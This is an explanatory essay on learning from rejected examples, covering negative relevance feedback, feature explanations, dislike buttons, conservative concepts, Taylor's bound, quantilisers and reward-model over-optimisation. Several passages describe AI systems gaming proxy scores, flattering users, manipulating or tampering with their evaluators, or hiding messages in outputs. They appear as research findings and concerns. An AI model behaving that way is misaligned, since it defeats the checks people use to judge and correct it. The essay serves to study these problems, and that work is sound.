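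## Handling negative examples of many different kinds

The employee rejected one draft because it was far too long and another because it was cold. Biased discriminant analysis moves both away from the drafts she approved, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with each. Those reasons would help the program evaluate future drafts. The program could model each rejected draft separately, ask her what was wrong, or turn her rejections into written rules.

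### A separate model for each rejected item

Wang, Fang and Zhai (2008), in *A Study of Methods for Negative Relevance Feedback*, looked at searches that had gone badly. The user has read the first ten results and found nothing relevant, so the search engine has ten negative examples and no positive ones. It uses them to reorder the next 1,000 results, giving each document D the score

S(Q, D) − β × N(D).

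Here S(Q, D) is document D's original match with the query Q, N(D) is its similarity to the rejected documents, and β sets the size of the penalty. One way to compute N(D) is to average the rejected documents into a single negative model and compare D with it. The other is to model each rejected document separately and take the highest of the ten similarities, so that D's score drops if it closely resembles any one of them.

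The employee's two rejections show the difference. The table measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel of width 3.

| Draft | Length | Warmth | Penalty from one averaged model | Penalty from separate models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly shorter than the rejected long draft | 9 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Approved by the employee | 5 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Halfway between the two rejected drafts | 7 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

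The averaged model penalises an approved draft exactly as much as a near-copy of a rejected one, and the midpoint most of all.

Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on news articles and government web pages, using only queries whose first ten results were all irrelevant. They represented documents either by word weights, as in Rocchio's method, or by word probabilities with common words discounted. They limited the penalty to the documents most similar to a negative model, because being unlike known bad documents is no sign that a document is good. The table gives mean average precision, which would be 1 if every relevant document ranked above every irrelevant one. When they tried two versions of a method, the table shows the better result.

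| Collection and representation | No feedback | Negatives subtracted from the query | One negative model | Separate models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, word probabilities | 0.0293 | 0.0325 | 0.0330 | 0.0363 |
| News, word weights | 0.0223 | 0.0222 | 0.0226 | 0.0233 |
| Government, word probabilities | 0.0257 | 0.0297 | 0.0300 | 0.0331 |
| Government, word weights | 0.0290 | 0.0301 | 0.0331 | 0.0294 |

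Separate models did best in three of the four rows, but the gains are small in absolute terms. In the first row, the first relevant document moved up the list, but the next ten results still averaged fewer than one relevant document, no more than before. The figures also use each method's best settings for these queries, which probably favours methods with more settings to adjust.

The last row shows how separate models can fail. One rejected web page produced a negative model whose most heavily weighted term was "xxxxx", because the method gives rare terms a high weight. Averaging ten pages dilutes such accidents, but a separate model relies on a single rejection, which doesn't show which of the item's many features caused it.

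The study also supports the idea that dislikes are scattered. Wang and colleagues built models from results the user had already seen and compared them with the next 50 results. The positive model was 1.6 times as similar to relevant documents as to irrelevant ones. The single negative model was only 1.06 times as similar to irrelevant documents as to relevant ones, and using separate negative models raised this ratio to 1.19.

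Separate models need no input from the person beyond her rejections, but they cover only faults she has already seen. Suppose bad drafts come in ten equally common kinds, and her rejections are a random sample of them. After three rejections, the next bad draft has a 73 per cent chance of being of a kind she hasn't rejected before. The chance is 35 per cent after ten rejections and doesn't fall below 5 per cent until she has made 29. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the gains grew as they used more of the ten rejected documents.

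### Asking what was wrong

The complaint "Too sweet for my taste", quoted in *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026), directly identifies the feature the person dislikes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) studies a formal version of this kind of feedback, in which the person explains only the program's mistakes.

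1. A new item arrives.
2. The program predicts the person's verdict and shows an earlier item with that verdict as its explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct verdict and names a feature that the new item has and the earlier one lacks.

For example, the program predicts that the employee will approve a draft because she approved a similar one on Monday. She replies that she won't, because the new draft promises a refund and Monday's didn't. The program then narrows the rule behind its prediction to exclude drafts that promise refunds.

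An algorithm from 2018 makes at most m² mistakes if the items fall into m groups, all items in a group get the same verdict, and a single feature separates any two groups with different verdicts. It needs at most m rules, one per group, and narrows each at most m − 1 times, once for every other group. If the employee's drafts are good, too long, icy or too free with refunds, m is 4 and the limit is 16 mistakes, however many features the program measures. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, construct a more extreme case in which a learner that sees only labels can make mistakes without limit, but one that also gets reasons makes at most one.

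These guarantees require correct reasons. Dasgupta and Sabato also allow for up to k exceptions, items that don't fit the groups and may come with misleading reasons. If at most s exceptions lead to the same misleading reason, their robust algorithm makes at most

(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. With four groups and no exceptions, the limit is 20. With three exceptions and s = 1, it is 77.

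The robust algorithm narrows a rule only after it has received the same reason more than s times. With s = 1, the employee's two rejections narrow no rule, because she gives a different reason for each. A program that acted on every reason immediately would learn faster, but one careless answer could permanently distort a rule. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that in some problems that correct reasons make easy, no algorithm can prevent wrong reasons from continually causing extra mistakes.

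The program also has to understand the reason. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer examples because it learns from people's preferences about features. The method assumes that the program can match a person's words to the right features, which is difficult when the words are ambiguous. "Too stiff" could refer to the greeting, the vocabulary or the lack of a joke. Even a clear reason may not specify the limit. The employee has approved a draft of length 5 and rejected one of length 10, so "too long" could mean anything above 5 or only above 9.

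### Turning rejections into written rules

The program could also propose a general rule, such as "nothing longer than a page", for the employee to accept or edit. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does this with topics. A language model lists a person's apparent interests, such as reality television, and the person can remove entries or add new ones. A removal lasts until the person reverses it, whatever the model infers later.

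Users rated about 88.5 per cent of the listed interests as accurate. They rejected others because they had viewed such content without being interested in it (41 per cent of rejections), because the interest had been temporary (29 per cent), or because they had no personal interest in the topic (only 21 per cent). Someone who has finished planning a wedding may want no more wedding videos this year without disliking them, so a permanent rule against them would misrepresent the rejection.

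Writing a rule takes more thought than clicking a button, because the person has to judge cases they haven't seen. The rule then covers all those cases at once, but it can also cover too many. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoNRec*, a study of the shopping service Taobao, object that many platforms block the whole category of any item a user rejects. In their example, a user who dislikes bulky footwear and wired audio equipment could no longer be shown any footwear or audio equipment.

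Two rejected pairs of bulky shoes fit "no bulky shoes" and "no shoes" equally well. One approved pair of slim shoes would eliminate the broader rule, so likes are useful even to a system that learns prohibitions. But neither likes nor the person's editing can supply a rule for a fault that nobody has thought of. Two rejections with different faults usually produce two rules, so the other eight kinds of bad draft in the earlier example are still allowed.

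### Whether dislike buttons change what people see

Recommender systems collect rejections on a huge scale, so they offer some evidence of how a dislike affects later recommendations. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), an audit of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, tested four controls in a randomised experiment. A recommendation counted as bad if it resembled a video the user had already rejected. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. One user removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, and dozens of videos with the same style of title appeared over the next three months.

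Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found much stronger effects on TikTok. They copied one automated account's viewing history to others so that they could compare reactions from the same starting point. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure is about the level for an account with no history.

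They then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of them and about equally well in the other 5. When the accounts went back to watching the topic, significantly more of it returned in 11 of the 15 runs after skipping, but in 5 after "Not interested". Some return is reasonable, since people change their minds. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video without wanting more of them, and viewing time doesn't show whether they have changed their mind. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that users of a video service sometimes flagged a video as unwanted even after watching it for a long time.

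The two audits differ in too many ways to show which platform responds better to negative feedback. Kaplan and colleagues also tested an easy case, in which each account was used to reject a single topic by marking every video that their classifier recognised as being about it. Real users are less consistent, and they press the same button for different reasons. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, 21 participants had used "Not interested". One valued it as a way to make the feed more varied after seeing too many similar posts, which doesn't require disliking any of those posts.

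Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test using Meta's named topics. They randomly assigned users to the existing filter for removed interests, or to the same filter plus a step that lowers the ranking of similar content. With the extra step, the share of removed interests that reappeared was 11.8 per cent lower on the same day and 24.0 per cent lower after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so we can't tell from them how many removed interests people still saw.

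Requests to add an interest are easier to satisfy than prohibitions, because one matching video is enough to fulfil a request, while a prohibition fails if even one unwanted video appears. On average, 79.6 per cent of the interests a person added led to a matching video on the same day. If a filter catches 95 per cent of unwanted videos and 50 of them come up, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

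Recommenders also affect which dislikes they can learn from. On Taobao, the next item a user rejected came from their most disliked category only 7 per cent of the time, and from one of their four most disliked only 17 per cent. When all rejections over the next seven days were counted, the figures rose to 18 and 48 per cent. Chen and colleagues explain that the service filters out items like those a user has repeatedly rejected, so the user gets few chances to reject them again. Some of the scatter in recorded dislikes therefore comes from the filter rather than the user's taste. Chen and colleagues also found that adding users' likes, which were far more numerous, made an existing method 45 per cent worse at predicting dislikes. Inverting a model of likes doesn't help either, because people feel neutral about most of the items they don't like.

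### Cheng's case for learning what people reject

In a position paper with no new experiments, Cheng argues that developers should centre training on rejections. His main claim is about the structure of positive and negative judgements, not about which kind is cheaper to collect.

On this view, what makes one answer better than another depends on who is asking and why, and the criteria depend on each other. For example, the reader's expertise affects how much detail is right and what counts as helpful or concise. No finite set of examples can cover all these combinations. A pairwise comparison reduces them to a single choice, and the model learns whatever simple pattern remains. One such pattern is agreement with the user, so Cheng regards sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter people and endorse their opinions, as a built-in result of training on preferences.

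Prohibitions, in contrast, are supposed to be discrete, independent, checkable and stable. An answer either contradicts itself or doesn't, and a false statement about the capital of Germany is false in every context. Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a universal claim but no number of confirmations proves it. Each new prohibition removes some possible answers and never restores any. He argues that after enough prohibitions, the remaining answers are approximately acceptable, and the model's ordinary ability with language is enough to choose among them.

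Cheng limits the argument to safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. He accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify in terms of what to avoid, and would keep preference learning for them. He also predicts that more capable models will give shorter, denser and less sycophantic answers because they have learned more about what to leave out. So far he supports this only with informal observations, and a developer could also get shorter answers by rewarding brevity.

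### Rejected examples and named rules

Zhou and Huang held that in image search, likes resemble one another and dislikes don't. Cheng seems to say the opposite, treating preferences as endless and prohibitions as a finite list. Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish a rejected example from a named rule. A rejected draft is a single point in feature space, while a rule such as "nothing longer than a page" excludes a whole region, including drafts that look nothing like each other. Rejected examples can therefore be scattered even if a short list of rules accounts for all of them.

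The two views also differ in scope. Zhou and Huang describe what one person wants from one search, such as pictures of horses, while Cheng describes good answers to every question anyone might ask. Good answers to one customer's email may be similar even though good answers in general are not.

But Cheng overgeneralizes when he claims that a single "undesirable" label "decisively excludes a region of response space". The label excludes only one answer. Which other answers it rules out depends on how the system measures similarity, or on a reason the person gives separately. Popper's argument doesn't justify the wider exclusion. One rejected draft refutes the claim that the employee accepts everything, but "she rejects every draft that promises a refund" is also a universal claim. By Popper's logic, no number of rejected drafts can prove it, and one approved draft that promises a refund would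 refute it.

The two approaches still conflict over drafts unlike anything the employee has seen, because a method built on her likes excludes them by default, while a list of prohibitions lets them through. The gushing one-liner from the first example is neither too long nor cold, so it breaks no rule based on her two rejections. Results from document search favour starting from likes. When Wang and colleagues gave Rocchio's method only negative examples, it always made the ranking worse, and adding relevant documents improved the ranking dramatically. Much of this employee's taste is also a matter of tone, which Cheng leaves to preference learning.

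### How far people agree about violations

If violations are easier to check than quality, people should agree about them more often. Cheng gives no agreement figures for either. Kaplan and colleagues had four raters judge whether videos were about cooking, fitness or sports betting. Their agreement was between 0.92 and 0.96 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So people can check a rule such as "nothing about betting" very reliably, at least on an easy test like this one, where half of the videos came from searches for the topic and the other half were random.

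However, people can agree that a video is about betting and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Kaplan and colleagues note that only some people would consider fitness videos potentially harmful. The raters' agreement is therefore evidence that people can check a video against a named rule, but not that they agree on which rules to have.

Cheng cites a finding that annotators judging quality sometimes prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones. This is evidence of bias, but annotators who share a bias can agree perfectly. Duan and colleagues found that the preferred answers in safety datasets were often harmful. Neither finding shows whether people agree more about harm than about quality. A direct comparison would have the same people judge the same answers for quality, for harm, and against a written rule.

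### Whether a growing list of rules is enough

A smaller set of permitted answers isn't necessarily a safer one, although Cheng is right that adding a prohibition can't enlarge the set. Suppose a draft has fifty independent features, and 49 rules each exclude half the range of a different feature. The permitted region is then about one part in 563 trillion of the original space. Suppose also that the fiftieth feature is how much of another customer's data the draft reveals, and that the upper half of its range is harmful. If no rule covers that feature because nobody foresaw the problem, half of the permitted region is still harmful.

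Some rules also depend on context. Cheng includes revealing private information among the violations a developer could list, but a company can properly send a customer's home address to that customer and not to a stranger. The rule needs an exception, which permits answers the rule had excluded, so the permitted region can now grow as well as shrink. Exceptions can also make a short list very long. Dasgupta and Sabato give a case with d features in which a single group with exceptions becomes at least d + 1 groups when the exceptions have to be part of the pattern, so fifty features would require at least 51 groups.

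Rules can also conflict so that no reply satisfies them all. If a customer asks nine complicated questions, the employee may be unable to obey both "nothing longer than a page" and "never leave a question unanswered". The second rule is a demand for helpfulness phrased as a prohibition. Almost any preference can be phrased this way, so negative wording alone doesn't make a rule discrete or easy to check. But if a developer leaves out demands for helpfulness, a program can avoid every violation by writing something bland and useless. The loss of helpfulness under D²O was a milder version of this problem.

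Some short prohibitions take endless work to enforce. Checking "State nothing false," for example, requires knowledge of every subject the program writes about. Cheng's claim that prohibitions are finite is therefore more convincing for the number of rules than for the work of enforcing them.

A program could combine the two approaches by sending only drafts that resemble the approved ones and break none of the employee's rules. The comparison with approved drafts would exclude the gushing one-liner, and a rule would exclude a short, warm draft that promises an unauthorised refund, even though it might look just like the approved drafts. But each test also blocks some good drafts. If a good draft has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests make their mistakes independently, the program will withhold 19 per cent of the good drafts it writes.

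## What happens when a system acts on the category it has learned

A program can use a learned category to sort drafts it has already written, or to search for the draft that scores highest. Searching is much riskier. Suppose one draft in 10,000 has an odd feature that earns it the top score, although the employee would hate it. A program that writes one draft per email and sends it if it passes will send such a draft about once in 10,000 emails. A program that writes many drafts per email and sends the highest scorer will send one much more often.

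| Drafts written per email | Chance of sending the odd kind |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

The category and its error rate on ordinary drafts are the same in every row. Choosing the highest-scoring draft selects for the category's mistakes as well as its successes. A program that builds drafts to score well, instead of choosing among ordinary ones, can also produce drafts that nobody would have written, and a test on ordinary drafts can't find the category's mistakes on those.

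### The burrito problem

Alignment researchers have mostly discussed this using burritos as the example. Suppose a system that is far better than people at engineering scans a few burritos and has to make another. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on an idea of the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the goal as making a real burrito that is safe to eat, not something that merely looks like one. This is difficult because the examples cover only what people and nature have produced so far, and the system can make many other things.

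A comment on *Communicating concepts in value learning* describes a burrito with a tiny self-replicating machine inside. No positive or negative example contains such a machine, and the burrito otherwise matches the positive examples, so it is closer to all of them than to any negative example. The same is true of a burrito containing a toxin that has never existed before.

Three features are enough to show this. The first measures how burrito-like an item is, and the other two measure botulinum toxin and ricin, both deadly poisons.

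| Item | Burrito-like | Botulinum | Ricin | Distance from the ricin burrito |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good burrito | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sandwich, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Botulinum burrito, rejected | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| New burrito with ricin | 10 | 0 | 1 | – |

With only the sandwich as a negative, the ricin burrito is ten times closer to the good burrito than to the sandwich, so the system accepts it. Adding the botulinum burrito as a second negative doesn't change this. Increasing the dose of ricin doesn't either, because the ricin burrito is always slightly closer to the good burrito than to the botulinum burrito. If the developer then adds a ricin burrito to the negatives, the system accepts a burrito containing radioactive iodine in the same way.

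Biased discriminant analysis does even worse here. Until someone rejects a burrito containing ricin, the liked and rejected items don't differ on the ricin feature, so the full method gives that feature no weight. It therefore counts a burrito made mostly of ricin as a perfect match.

One poisoned example would be enough if the system had a feature for "harms whoever eats it", since all three poisons score high on that. *Communicating concepts in value learning* expresses hope that a system could learn useful features of this kind from unlabelled data, but doubt that even a superintelligence would learn to detect safety from a million scans of burritos. The paper treats the superintelligence as more trustworthy if it has also observed what happens to people who eat them.

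### Conservative concepts

Yudkowsky instead proposes changing which rule the system picks. On the Arbital page, a person answers questions about a hidden numerical concept. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | Numbers up to 100 that it accepts |
| --- | --- |
| All odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
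| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

Ordinary training tends towards the simplest rule, "all odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. The second and third rules are conservative concepts, because they are narrow but still fairly simple. The last rule is the most conservative, but it isn't simple, and a system that had seen five burritos and followed such a rule could never make a sixth. The size principle also favours small sets, but for a statistical reason. Yudkowsky is concerned that a wrongly accepted burrito might kill someone.

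The hope is that developers won't have to think of every poison. Good burritos happen to contain none, so a narrow rule based on good burritos excludes all the poisoned ones.

Arbital adds that the rule should cover the causes of what the system observes, because a safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical images. It also says the system's plans should be conservative, such as buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building nanomachines. If only an unusual plan will work, the system could flag the unusual step for a person to check.

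Familiar methods can still be harmful. In another of Arbital's examples, a system has to produce smiles. A conservative version wouldn't fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, but it might give people heroin, an existing drug with a record of making people smile. Arbital claims only that this is closer to the intended goal, and acknowledges that a powerful enough search might find a dangerous item inside a narrow category.

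### Penalising false positives

In the discussion under the Arbital page, one commenter suggests that the idea amounts to training a simple classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity).

Yudkowsky had already replied to a similar suggestion that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so a proposal has to specify how.

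The number example suggests that he was right. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven answers, so its false positive rate is zero and stays zero whether it is multiplied by 100 or by a million. The choice then depends on the complexity term, on which "all odd numbers" scores better than the narrower rules. The penalty works only if the developer measures false positives on the items the system might produce, which nobody has labelled.

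One way around this is to treat every item outside the examples as a possible false positive and penalise the classifier for how much of the space it accepts. Alex Turner proposed this in *open category classification*, a 2018 post about classifiers that can answer "I don't know". He points out that an ordinary cat classifier divides the whole space of images into two regions, when nearly all of it should be "unknown". Developers can't train "unknown" as a class, because the items in it have nothing in common. Turner instead adds a penalty to the loss for the share of the space that the classifier assigns to known classes. One commenter considered penalising the volume multiplied by the complexity of the boundary, then realised that a classifier could reduce this product to zero by answering "unknown" to everything.

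The volume is easy to calculate for simple rules. If drafts have 20 possible lengths and 11 levels of warmth, a rule that accepts three of each covers 9 of the 220 combinations, or about 4 per cent. The calculation is hard for neural networks. Testing random images is nearly useless because almost all of them are noise. Turner prefers to compress each image into a short list of numbers and search for the edges of the accepted region in that smaller space, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the length of the list. He suggests trying the idea first on very small inputs, and reports no experiments.

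Turner's penalty has the same weakness as the artificial items that Tax and Duin scattered around the likes. A classifier could greatly reduce the volume it accepts by rejecting images of static, and still accept a convincing poisoned burrito.

An older approach, "Knows What It Knows" learning, lets the system defer to a person a limited number of times. Turner objects that it makes unrealistic assumptions about the data, and that nobody has an efficient version for models as complex as neural networks.

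### Relying on a check that someone can run

Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, suggested that conservatism might follow from handling uncertainty properly. The system would consider many hypotheses about what a burrito is, then make the thing most likely to be one, which may differ from the most burrito-like thing. In the email example, the two-class rule scores the gushing one-liner highest, but Tenenbaum's formula gives its length only a 16 per cent chance of being acceptable. A program that maximised this probability would stay between lengths 3 and 5.

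In his reply, Yudkowsky imagines a system trained with fresh burritos as positive examples and stale ones as negative examples. It might keep removing traces of staleness, far beyond any burrito people have eaten, unless one of its hypotheses was that a burrito can be too fresh. He also worries about a system that learns to model the person who supplies the labels. The item most likely to get a "yes" could then be a strange object whose appearance makes that person feel certain.

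Christiano (2016) distinguished two cases. In the first, the developer hopes the system will extend the concept "burrito" to new items in the way people intended, and Christiano called himself hopeless about this. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever some process would identify as a burrito given enough time, and the developer can actually run that process. The system then only has to avoid mistakes about the process's verdict. If it can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it can earn high rewards by making definite burritos, so ordinary training should make it cautious without special work on conservatism.

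The two mainly disagree about whether such a judge is possible. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that the system could never tamper with and that would catch poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the difficulty depends on how powerful the judge has to be, and that the task looks much less frightening if the judge needs to be only modestly more powerful than the system. The judge has to examine only about 1 per cent of the output, so it can use 50 times as much computing power on each item as the system did. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough but wasn't sure, and he regarded finding a reliable judging strategy as the biggest open problem in his approach.

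The employee judges tone well, so tone falls under Christiano's second case. But she can't judge a refund figure she can't look up. Occasional checks also work better for training than for preventing single disasters. If she reads a random 1 per cent of what the program sends, a ruinous email has a 99 per cent chance of going out unread.

### Taylor's bound

Jessica Taylor's 2015 post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, replaces the boundary with probabilities. The system first learns a distribution b from the good burritos. This natural distribution gives each possible burrito the probability that it would turn up in the ordinary way. The system then makes burritos according to an output distribution f, which may differ from b because the machine can't make most natural burritos or because people want only the best ones. Taylor measures the unnaturalness of f, in bits, by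 the largest factor by which it makes any burrito more likely:

u = log₂ of the maximum of f(x)/b(x).

Let c(x) be the harm done by burrito x, which can be zero but not negative. No burrito is more than 2ᵘ times as likely under f as under b, so

Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ Σ 2ᵘ b(x)c(x) = 2ᵘ Σ b(x)c(x).

The expected harm from the system's burritos is thus at most 2ᵘ times the expected harm from natural ones.

With u = 10, the factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If one natural burrito in a million kills someone, at most about one in 977 of the system's burritos will. If the natural rate is one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Because c can be any kind of harm, the developer doesn't need to list the poisons, as long as natural burritos rarely contain them.

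One simple choice of f is to draw from b but keep only the burritos that the machine can make. If those have a total probability of 1/1,024 under b, each becomes 1,024 times as likely and u is again 10. Taylor warns that this choice can be disastrous. Suppose the machine can make only burritos that contain dangerous nanomachines. The kind of learner she has in mind never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the machine will certainly make one of them. The developer can at least use u as a warning. If everything the machine can make has a total probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ under b, u is 200, and a developer who had set a limit of 10 would stop the machine.

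Taylor notes that a strict limit on departures from the old ways of making burritos could paralyse the system, because any new way produces arrangements of atoms that the old ways would almost never have produced. She also has no clear way to decide which departures are safe.

Repetition is another problem, because a batch of 100 independent burritos at 10 bits each has a total unnaturalness of 1,000 bits. This doesn't matter much if each burrito does harm separately, since the expected harms add up. But 100 burritos together could carry information about f that no single one does, and Taylor suggests that this could include dangerous messages. A possible remedy is to also limit the unnaturalness of the process that chooses f.

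Making one burrito could also change the course of history, for better or worse, through butterfly effects. Suppose half of all natural burritos eventually do 1,000 units of harm and the other half do 1,000 units of good, so the average net effect is zero. Picking only from the harmful half takes one bit. This doubles the expected harm from 500 to 1,000, the most the bound allows, but it also removes the expected good, so the average net effect becomes 1,000 units of harm.

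More examples can also make matters worse. People who show the system a wider range of burritos presumably mean that more variety is fine. But b then spreads its probability more thinly, so a given f may count as more unnatural. Taylor suggests raising the limit as examples accumulate.

When a person has given only a few labels, b is the hardest part to learn. The post assumes a hypercomputer, a machine with unlimited computing power, to learn it. Three approved emails aren't enough to tell whether a leaked address turns up in one email in a thousand or one in a million, and the guarantee depends on that number. The program would have to learn b from a large collection of ordinary emails. The bound would then protect the person from unusual disasters, but it would reflect little of their taste.

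### Quantilisers

Taylor applied the same bound to systems that pursue a goal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximisers. Its example of a maximiser is a system that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal even if doing so causes a crash.

A quantiliser ranks the actions in a base distribution by score, then picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so u = log₂(1/q), and the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q = 1/1,024, u is 10 bits.

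Suppose the employee's program writes 10,240 ordinary drafts, one of which is harmful and also has the highest score. A maximiser will certainly send it. A quantiliser with q = 1/1,024 picks at random from the ten highest-scoring drafts, so it sends the harmful one 10 per cent of the time. The other nine score nearly as high, so the quantiliser loses little by sending one of them instead.

Comments on Taylor's earlier post raise a problem with the guarantee. It limits expected harm, but if lost benefits also count, it doesn't limit how much worse the result can be than a random choice. Defenders answer that the point is to avoid rare catastrophes, and that most of the actions a quantiliser might choose aren't catastrophic. This answer is convincing only if the base distribution is already quite safe. If one ordinary draft in 100 is harmful, a quantiliser with q = 1/1,024 has no useful guarantee.

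### When the examples share an accident

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, considers examples that share an irrelevant feature. In his story, a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon in the world's food. All the burritos the system sees have the raised level, so it learns that burritos have it. By the time the system has to make a burrito, the radiation has faded. No burrito it can make matches b, and the unnaturalness is infinite.

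The developers might respond by giving the system more options. Suppose some example burritos contained bits of tin foil, so that b allows some metal. The system can now fill a burrito with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon atoms until the level of radioactivity is right. Allowing nanomachines makes the output more natural by Taylor's measure, because this burrito has some probability under b while one made without them has none.

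Taylor objected that natural burritos don't contain nanomachines, so such a burrito would still be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed but replied that it wouldn't be ruled out, while every normal burrito would, and added that he might have chosen a better example. A firm limit on u would still block the nanomachine burritos in this story. If they have a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ under b, u drops from infinity to 40, which is well above a limit of 10. The danger is that when a limit blocks everything, developers may widen the options until something passes, which would let the nanomachines in.

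Something similar could happen with more ordinary technology. Suppose every email the employee has approved carries a December date. In July, a reply with a false December date resembles the emails she approved more closely than one with the correct date.

### How far scores and quality come apart

A reward model is a learned category of good answers, and training a language model to raise the reward model's score is a dangerous kind of search. The standard measurements come from Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, then fell beyond some point.

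Aouad and colleagues add the amount of training data. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that a system trained on M comparisons can improve on the original by at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so optimising far beyond K = ln(1 + 2pM) can't bring any further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

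The employee's three approvals and two rejections make six pairs. At p = 1, the most favourable value, the useful limit on K is ln 13 ≈ 2.6, and the possible gain is at most about 2.3σ. Choosing the best of N drafts gives a K of about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so six pairs support choosing from at most about 34 drafts. With 300,000 comparisons, 50,000 times as many, the limit on K is 13.3 and the maximum gain is 5.2σ, slightly more than double.

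In the simplified model, a comparison gives information only about the answers in it, whereas a real reward model generalises from their features to other answers. The formula still explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It is less certain that the same numbers would hold for a single person's taste.

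A limit on K also protects less well than a limit on Taylor's u, because K averages the log-ratio over the system's outputs, while u takes the maximum. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of producing something that had a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the original model, and otherwise behaves as before. K is then only about 4.9 bits, but u is about 493 bits.

Written criteria don't remove the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained with rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a judge uses to grade each answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the score on a separate gold measure peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score on the training measure kept rising, to 72 per cent. By step 600, the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

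A flawed reward model doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so searching harder does no damage. Depending on the error, quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. Errors do damage when the search favours them. The paper cites a prompt change that raised a measure of how well the model's explanations matched the reference ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The change did this by copying the reference explanations' vocabulary, and the model got no more precise at identifying defects.

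These experiments used larger models, rubrics or answer keys as judges. They show that optimising for a proxy makes it diverge from a better measure, but not how far either is from what people would choose. In Meta's live test, real users supplied the heart reactions, but the fall in helpfulness was measured using another model's scores.

### Whether caution helps

Several recent methods lower the reward for unfamiliar answers, which is conservatism in a form that developers can run. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for a language model's ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike these, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. The system then picks the answer with the highest

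reward − λ × (prediction error).

A three-billion-parameter model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the chosen answer was checked against the correct one. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
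| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K and some of it on the other two tests, even though the small network had trained only on GSM8K questions. On the other two, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. Caution helped there mainly because the reward model was so poor.

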